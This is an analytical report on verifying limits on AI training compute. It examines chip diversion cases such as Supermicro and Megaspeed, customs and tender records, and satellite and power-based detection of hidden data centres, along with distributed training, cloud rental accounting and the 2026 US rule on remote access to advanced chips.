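Flows into Malaysia are harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia might have been building data centres, passing chips on to China, or both. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's export figures would assume the disputed $3.2 billion of servers were still in the country. This is a problem for any estimate of national stocks that uses customs records, as Epoch AI's database of chip imports does.

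Border checks have caught very little by comparison. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 more in October, and linked the suspected network to seizures worth over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That amount is less than 1% of the gap, although the gap covers earlier years.

Malaysia has required a permit to export or re-export high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, but companies can import them without one. In late November 2026, its trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so that Malaysia could monitor them, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Auditors working from national records would also have difficulty identifying chip owners, because the government has no list of them.

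### Tenders and company registers

C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public documents for smaller transactions. In Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

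Together these come to $15.1 million, less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. But unlike national trade totals, a tender can identify the institution that will use the chips, so an inspector would know where to go.

Customs data can also be incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some high-value entries in C4ADS's data had no figures for cost, insurance, weight or freight, and that their declared values were suspiciously round. An auditor could search for such entries automatically. A search for unusual peaks would also have found the $8.7 million of trade that one Hong Kong company accounted for on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States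 tightened its controls.

C4ADS also used corporate records to study Megaspeed's ownership and found a complicated group of ultimate owners who might have ties to China. Nvidia had said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. Both could be true, because a register of direct shareholders may not list the people behind them. A chip-owner directory would therefore need to record ultimate owners as well as the companies that hold the chips.

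### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The men were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro); Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). According to the indictment, they placed the orders through a company in Southeast Asia.

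That company should have stood out in Supermicro's own accounts. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that it provided about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025. According to the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, it also lacked the capacity to store or use all the servers it was buying. Auditors could check for such shortfalls by comparing each large buyer's orders with the floor space and power at its declared sites.

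Supermicro's auditors checked the buyer for compliance, but prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived them and that one auditor was off-site when he should have been inspecting. The auditors would have been harder to deceive if they had asked each server to sign a fresh message, as in location verification.

The sales began in 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the indictment, but the case did not become public until March 2026. Before then, an outside researcher who counted only public cases would have missed the largest one.

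Sun has since pleaded guilty, and Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating with the investigation. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Sun's plea came after Epoch AI's study and strengthens the evidence for the largest case in the study's total, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China.

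### The Megaspeed case

The United States began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, about a year after the company was founded, when officials monitoring possible chip diversion noticed suspicious activity. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* attributes this to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. Officials suspected that Megaspeed, which became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, had passed restricted chips to China.

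In September 2024, a US export official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of the size of its purchases. The visit raised concerns that Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes might be moved elsewhere after the inspection, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of *New York Times* reporting. US officials suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no proof. With a list of every chip Megaspeed had bought, the official could have checked the identifiers in the boxes against it and asked where the rest were.

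Investigators requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, and US and Singaporean officials then visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. But one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia says it had permission from the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. A list that named only the parent company would not have flagged an order from the subsidiary.

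The *New York Times* made the case public in October 2025. In December, Bloomberg published the comparison of imports and site counts that left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Both types of record came from ordinary business and compliance work, but the comparison appeared more than a year after the first official inspection.

In November 2026, Bloomberg found more evidence in loan documents from a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. A company there had offered a rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filing gave the serial number.

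Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought it. Three days after the story appeared, it announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai and would stop supplying the customer if the customer had broken their agreement.

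This case is the best public demonstration so far of how identifiers could help an audit. One serial number was enough to identify the manufacturer and then the first buyer, and a chip-owner directory would have identified the later holders too. Another company at the same site had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but no serial numbers, which The Straits Times notes makes them harder to trace. The rack weighs more than 1,500 kg, and Jensen Huang once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

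The loan records may cover many more chips. Reuters found that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment to raise money. If all of it were AI servers at the Supermicro price, that would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents, half of what a 100-day frontier training run needs. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent chips to the site, and the rack's route from Malaysia to Shanghai is still unknown.

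In late November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion but doesn't say that any occurred. Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any of the chips it imported. The trade ministry never gave the subsidiary a permit to do so, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Singapore's police are investigating separately.

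Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and has opened an internal investigation. The Justice Department's criminal investigation, which followed the June 2025 visit, was still open in early December 2026, more than two years after the first US inspection. Someone with the 50,000 missing chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, could have completed many 100-day training runs while investigators were still trying to locate the chips.

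### What the manufacturer knew

Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being diverted. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The company had also said it tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. Such sampling can reveal missing chips only if it starts from a list of the chips that should be there.

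Huang was more cautious when he testified to Congress in December 2026. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), a Democratic congressman said after a closed hearing that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, though not specifically Nvidia's. At a public hearing two days later, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted "to get to the bottom of this".

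According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries. Nvidia's sales department presumably could have answered the first question. Auditors should get such figures directly from company records and should not treat a seller's assurance as independent evidence, because the seller profits from the sales.

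### When a state hides its own chips

In these cases, private companies and individuals were allegedly evading American law, and China's government had little reason to conceal the results. Because selling the chips is legal inside China, dealers advertised them, universities named them in tenders and a bank listed them as collateral. Chinese customs also recorded server imports that Malaysia had not recorded as exports.

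A government with a secret training project could avoid leaving most of this evidence. It could buy through its own agencies instead of dealers, pay in cash instead of borrowing, and keep the shipments out of its published trade figures. Epoch AI's resale method would then have nothing to count, and the mirror comparison would work only if the exporting country had recorded the goods. The 25% detection rate is uncertain even for commercial smuggling, and it is probably an overestimate for a careful state.

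Investigators would also have less power. The United States could demand records from Nvidia, arrest Liaw in California and negotiate a guilty plea with Sun. American auditors who suspected the Chinese government of diverting chips could not do any of this in Shanghai without its consent, and Chinese auditors would likewise need the US government's consent in Texas.

A state can't easily alter records held in other countries, such as Gigabyte's shipping records in Taiwan or Malaysia's import records, so these should still be useful. If a state diverted imported chips, auditors could trace them at least to the last foreign seller. Chips that a state makes and installs at home, such as Huawei's in China, may have no foreign record, so auditors would have to depend on the factory counts.

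A secret project that needed many suppliers would also run a larger risk of exposure. Suppose it collected 29,000 chips through ten separate channels, each with a 25% chance of being exposed. The chance that at least one would be exposed is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. If the chance for each channel were 10%, the total would still be about 65%. These figures assume the channels are independent. Exposing one would reveal only a tenth of the chips, but it would give auditors a reason to look for the others. A state using a single official channel would avoid this added risk, which is another reason a state is harder to catch than a group of smugglers.

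An agreement could improve on export enforcement most by working faster. Prosecutors can take years to collect enough evidence to prove a crime, while auditors would only need the right to see the chips. If owners had to present any chip that had not replied for 30 days, Megaspeed would have had to produce the 50,000 missing chips or identify who had taken them over. If it had sold them legally, it could have cleared itself in weeks.

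## Finding clusters that were not declared

To train a model on diverted chips, someone has to install them in a building, power them, cool them and connect them to one another. Auditors who have lost track of some chips, or never had a record of them, can therefore search for the building. Researchers already find and measure sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, mainly from satellite images and public documents. The 29,000 chips for a 100-day frontier run would need much less power than that, and their owner could divide them among several buildings.

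### What a cluster reveals

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Satellites can photograph the cleared land, foundations, steel frame, roof and, finally, cooling equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. A developer who moves into an existing building avoids most of this visible construction.

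Electricity is harder to avoid. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 of them uses about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, so 29,000 chips would need about 35 MW. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines for loads of that size, and says it is unlikely that any large data centre now relies on buried lines.

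Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the owner has to get out of the building. Modern AI data centres produce so much that the cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof. Most sites also have rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails.

Whoever builds an undeclared cluster has to order all this equipment, along with transformers, network switches and optical links (the fibre connections that carry data between racks and buildings). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private records could help to reveal hidden sites. Orders for fast optical links are probably more informative than orders for transformers, which a factory might also need. Job advertisements for builders and technicians, and the workers' social media posts, could also point to a site, and one of the workers might report it.

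### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for estimating a site's computing power from outside. Its researchers start with a lead, often from a news report, a company announcement or a database. If they know only the county, they may search low-resolution satellite images for freshly cleared land, then look at sharper ones. They found Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed the match by comparing them with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

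A data centre can look much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, measure the fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. The power available for computing, or IT power, is then:

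IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. If the researchers know or can guess the type of chip, they can estimate the number:

chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers.

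A picture of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1, the building could supply about 190 MW to its computers, enough for about 160,000 H100s at 1.2 kW each.

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Within that range, the Omaha building could hold between 113,000 and 222,000 H100s. The type of chip adds uncertainty, because Epoch AI often has to infer it from what the owner was buying at the time. By Epoch AI's figures, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses different chips, has about 790.

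Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They reduce such errors by comparing independent sources. For Abilene, they had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building and settled on 147 MW.

Even at this well-documented site, the estimates for a single building differ by 51 MW, which is more power than 29,000 H100s need. Satellite images are therefore a poor way to check a large declared site for undeclared chips. An extra 35 MW would be within the factor of 1.4 at any site that had declared more than about 90 MW, so inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips.

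### How much the survey covers

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the estimate was about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The survey now includes 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 157 MW each.

Most of the missing 54% is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it warns that data centres below 100 MW are easier to miss and could add up to significant computing power. Some larger buildings are also difficult to measure. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can house tens of thousands of chips.

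The survey's coverage of secret sites would be lower than 46%. Many of Epoch AI's leads come from companies that publicise their projects and from local governments that publish permits, and a state building a secret cluster would presumably prevent both. Epoch AI's progress over the past year is still encouraging for auditors, who would have more money, more satellites and a list of declared sites to rule out.

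### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

The FAS study tested satellite images on two known sites. One was a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel frame appears to have been nearing completion only in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images would at least have given an auditor a reason to ask.

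At the other site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, a violation was visible from the air. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. An auditor would similarly compare what an owner has declared with what is visible. Power estimates for the site were much less precise than the turbine count, at roughly 200 to 500 MW against a published figure of 300 MW.

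FAS is more pessimistic about finding data centres from scratch. The buildings may be too generic to recognise, the equipment varies between companies and countries, and clouds can hide a site for long periods. Buying one set of high-resolution images of all 9.6 million square kilometres of China would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price in the study's range. Governments have their own satellites, but people or software would still have to examine the images, and FAS describes automated detection as mostly conceptual so far.

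Thermal images might help, because servers are easier to hide than the heat they give off. FAS mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can show details as small as 3.5 metres, but leaves testing such images to future research. A hot roof would also be weak evidence by itself, since factories and bakeries have hot roofs too.

### Small sites

All 29,000 H100s could fit on one site of about 35 MW, well below the size at which Epoch AI expects to miss data centres. Newer chips would need less power, about 23 MW for 29,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's ratio of power to H100-equivalents.

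If the owner divided the H100s among six sites, each would have about 4,800 chips and draw just under 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of roughly 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, any of which might have room for such a cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the full range of that estimate, made by Pilz and Heim in 2023, as 335 to 1,325, with 70% confidence. Pilz and Heim also put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. The first range is probably too low, because it omits some company-owned and Chinese data centres.

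*How to Catch a GPU* also considers a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 1 MW. Outsiders could not identify a cluster of that size by its power use, because large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration also draw power continuously. A 6 MW cluster would stand out a little more, but it could still be mistaken for a small factory or an ordinary data centre.

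The owner might not use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think it would be difficult but feasible for a state to supply hundreds of megawatts covertly. Auditors would need the electricity company's cooperation to monitor the grid, and they would still miss such a site if they monitored nothing else.

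Power will become a weaker signal. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If better algorithms also cut the operations needed for a given capability to a sixth, the power needed would fall from 35 MW to less than 4 MW after one year. The power needed would fall much more slowly for a cluster that kept up with the frontier.

### Training one model at several sites

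Dividing the chips among sites helps a violator only if the chips can still train one model together. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model and processes different data. The sites normally combine their results and update every copy after each step, so the connection between them has to be fast.

Large companies already train models across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. The connections between buildings had only a third to an eighth of the full bandwidth, but they carried just 11.3% of the traffic. Meta reports high chip utilisation and is preparing to train across regions more than 200 km apart. An executive quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* calls the company's new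 data centres a network of sites that supports a single job.

Sites can be even farther apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* mentions an Nvidia test on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. It also works out a plan for 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre, with 10 gigawatts of power in total. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and training would take at most 5% longer. Nobody has built this, but the calculation is based on existing equipment.

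Networks for such large runs should be easy to notice. The 23-site plan needs 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Microsoft's network between its AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits a second, according to a company executive quoted in *multicluster training*, a set of technical notes. An auditor could look for the trenches, switches and contracts that such networks require.

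A smaller project can manage with much less bandwidth, because researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site takes many training steps by itself before sharing its changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters that took about 235,000 steps to train. Over a home connection of 60 megabits a second, exchanging data after every step would take 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, it would take about three years over a 100-gigabit connection, which ordinary data centres can buy. Sharing changes only every 100 steps would cut that to about 12 days.

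Google tested a version of this method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), training a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four US regions. Training ran about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre, whereas ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. Google did not reserve extra bandwidth, which put the ordinary method at a disadvantage but made the test a realistic measure of what a project could do without special cables.

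In a simulation of eight data centres training a model with 5 billion parameters in one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 183 gigabits a second of bandwidth to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The new method needed 3, or 0.75 with compression. It can also combine different generations of chips, so a violator would not need a uniform set.

The size of the quality loss is less certain. Douillard and colleagues matched the benchmark results of ordinary training with models of up to 9 billion parameters. The run that used the most compute trained a smaller model, with 5 billion parameters, on more data and took roughly 3 × 10²² operations, about 3,300 times fewer than 10²⁶. In an earlier study, cited in Epoch AI's article, going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A violator would then need about 43,500 chips instead of 29,000, or 150 days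 instead of 100. Auditors should probably assume that a state would accept this. Scher and Thiergart think that even a 30% higher cost for 20 sites would be well within the budget of a state that wanted to cheat.

Volunteer projects that train over the public internet are further behind. Epoch AI found that the largest volunteer runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest frontier runs. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Even if both trends continued, volunteer projects would need more than five years to catch up. They would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than two years at the same growth rate. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade, but a state could use the same techniques with its own chips.

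### Chips or buildings first

One of Scher and Thiergart's three arguments for tracking chips rather than data centres is that auditors may not be able to detect the sites that matter. AI chips look much like other hardware, some can run with ordinary air cooling, and the 6 MW that a cluster of 5,000 chips uses is too little to attract attention. They consider it feasible for a state that has the chips to hide each of these clusters.

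They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI. A rule that covered every data centre above 5 MW would send inspectors to hundreds or thousands of buildings. Most of these would have no AI chips, and some run classified government networks. The AI share has presumably grown since then, but governments would still object to unnecessary inspections of their most sensitive sites.

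They also point out that the narrow supply chain makes chips easier to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly concludes that distributed training makes hidden sites harder to find but does not affect the chain of custody for chips.

These arguments are strong for chips on the register. They don't help with a chip that a fab never recorded, or one that its owner left out of the first inventory, because it would never appear as missing. Unless an insider reports such a chip, the only way to discover it is to find the site that houses it.

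Site detection also works best when many chips are missing from the register. One million unregistered H100s would need about 1.2 gigawatts, more than the largest known AI data centre. Their owner could divide them into 200 clusters of 5,000, but would have to keep all 200 secret. If each cluster had a 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one was exposed would be 98%. With six clusters, it would be 11%. These figures assume that exposures are independent, and a careful state might keep the risk for each cluster below 2%.

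Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centres, but expect chips to be the more reliable target. That seems right for a project that needs 29,000 chips. With good factory and ownership records, auditors would have a reasonable chance of noticing that so many chips were missing, and much less chance of noticing six ordinary-looking buildings.

### Adding up weak evidence

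Auditors can still learn something from signals that prove little individually. The usual tool is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal at a hidden cluster / chance of the signal at an ordinary site

Auditors start with the odds that a site is hiding a cluster and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each signal they find. Suppose there are 10,000 possible sites and six of them have hidden clusters. Before looking at any evidence, the odds for each site are 6 to 9,994, or a chance of 0.06%. The other numbers in this example are also illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

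| Signal | Chance at a hidden cluster | Chance at an ordinary site | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hidden cluster so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High power use day and night | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.5% |
| More cooling than the declared use needs | 60% | 6% | 10 | 4.6% |
| Orders for fast optical links | 50% | 2% | 25 | 55% |
| Job advertisements for AI cluster technicians | 30% | 6% | 5 | 86% |

&nbsp;

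No signal in the table would be convincing alone. For example, about 1,000 ordinary sites would have high power use day and night, along with four or five of the hidden clusters. But a site with all four signals would have an 86% chance of containing a hidden cluster.

Only about 7% of hidden clusters would show all four signals, so auditors should not wait for all of them. They could instead visit every site that shows the first two. They would then inspect about 60 ordinary sites and three of the six hidden clusters, and finding one cluster might be enough to expose the project.

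This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that among ordinary sites, and among hidden clusters, one signal doesn't make another more likely. Power use and cooling are not independent, since a cold-storage warehouse has high power use and a large cooling system because it refrigerates goods. Suppose half of the ordinary sites with high power use also have unusually large cooling systems. Once auditors know that a site's power use is high, the likelihood ratio for cooling falls from 10 to 1.2. The final chance drops from 86% to 42%, and inspectors who visited every site with both signals would go to about 500 ordinary sites instead of 60.

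A new kind of evidence is more useful than more evidence of the same kind. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends power monitoring as a complement to satellite images, because a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power. Supplier records would help further, since a refrigerated warehouse may also draw a lot of power but would not need thousands of fast optical links. Several news articles based on the same leak should count as one signal.

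Signals can also be linked because the same government controls them. An American auditor should therefore not treat a clean Chinese electricity reading, building permit and customs entry as three independent pieces of evidence, and a Chinese auditor should be equally careful with official American records. A satellite photograph would be a more independent check.

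## Capacity that is rented rather than owned

Auditors could account for every chip in the world and still miss a banned training run, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. Suppose a cloud provider declares 100,000 chips and keeps them at their declared address. It then rents 29,000 of them to a customer for 100 days, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would find that every serial number matched the declaration, and location checks such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would show that no chip had moved.

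Renting is already common. Chips abroad that Chinese companies used remotely were the largest source in ChinaTalk's count of the computing power available to them, at about a million H100-equivalents. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that US controls stopped these companies from buying advanced chips, but they could still rent them in other countries, including parts of Southeast Asia. A register of owners would list those chips under the names of the data-centre companies.

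### Records that would show the user

Providers already keep much of what an auditor would need. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe what they collect, drawing on earlier work about regulating AI through the cloud:

| Record | What it would show | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Who opened the account | Yes |
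| Number and type of chips, rental period | Chip-hours sold | Yes |
| Traffic between machines and in and out of the site | Whether the machines could be training one model | Yes |
| How heavily each chip is working | Whether the chips were in use | Some do |
| The customer's code and data | What the chips were doing | No |

Auditors would also need to know each customer's beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately control it. Otherwise, a developer that set up two companies would look like two unrelated customers. Identifying beneficial owners can take a lot of work, as C4ADS found with Megaspeed.

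A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A provider's accounts should balance in chip-hours, much as a warehouse's should balance in chips:

chip-hours available = chip-hours sold + own use + idle time

In a 90-day quarter, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. To hide the customer with 29,000 chips, the provider would have to conceal about 63 million of those hours. If it reported them as idle, 29% of its capacity would appear unused, which would be odd while chips are scarce. Its electricity bill would also be far too high for that much idle capacity. Malaysia may soon collect some of the figures for such a check. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

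Some customers rent chips only to rent them out again, so resellers would have to keep the same accounts. Auditors could then follow the chip-hours to the final user. Records of traffic between chips would help auditors decide which large customers to look at first, since training produces much more of this traffic than inference does.

### The US rule on remote access

The United States has begun to regulate renting computing power abroad through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Apart from its foundry provisions, the rule's main addition is a new section of the export regulations, quoted in National Law Review. The new section requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, restricted companies with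 more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power.

A company is restricted if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while National Law Review counts 22. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country.

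Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would exceed the threshold.

The threshold is low enough to seem strict in 2026. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But it may be about right by 2028 if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, because about 800 H100s could then train a model in 100 days that is as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today.

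The threshold also applies only to how much computing power a customer can use at once. A restricted company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds it, and one that rents 750 for a year doesn't, although the second company gets 27 times as much computing. An audit would need to count chip-hours as well.

The provision on changes of use comes closest to what an audit would need. If a data centre abroad starts providing restricted companies with more than the threshold, the rule treats this as a new transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this applies even if the equipment stays in the same building with the same operator. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them.

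Chip sellers must now find out about a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight quotes the requirement to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's customer checks. Those checks must establish whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The checks must also cover the customers' own customers, because the rule applies to a company outside those countries that trains models for a restricted company or provides it with models.

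Sellers therefore have a strong reason to avoid secretive buyers. But they keep most of this information themselves and hand it over when the government asks, so there is no central record of rentals. The rule does require monthly reports on chips that go to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to National Law Review, these reports list the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents, and the quantity and TPP of the chips. They would be useful for a chip-owner directory, but they don't cover the people who rent the chips.

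Most of the world's AI computing power is outside the rule's reach. Like other export controls, the rule leaves out chips installed in the United States, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents from an American data centre, as National Law Review notes. It also doesn't restrict American, European or Indian customers renting for themselves, whatever they train. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, is exempt too, as long as the seller reports the arrangement. Auditors would struggle to confirm from outside that a company runs only recommender systems, since it can train language models on the same chips.

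### Splitting a job among providers

The threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked" data centres, which pool their resources over a network. A customer with 750 H100s at each of 39 unrelated providers would have over 29,000 chips but be below the threshold at every provider. If the customer connected them to train one model, the US government might argue that the sites were linked, but the providers might not know about each other. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear under the rule whether an operator must add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers.

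Seferis and Fist call this problem compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank payments to stay below reporting limits. A customer could train a model in stages, moving it from one provider to the next, or train it at several providers at once. The customer could also disguise the training as another kind of job, such as a weather simulation.

They argue that regulators could probably detect all of this if five assumptions hold. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, and that providers record the size, speed and network traffic of each job, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They also assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, so it is enough to force a secret run to take three years or more.

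Providers would first flag any job that exceeded a limit on total operations, operations per second or traffic between machines. The limit on total operations would have to be well below the legal limit, so that it also caught the pieces of a larger job. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs at 10²⁴, which is about 290 H100s for 100 days. Regulators would then add up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined job was too large or too fast, they would inspect.

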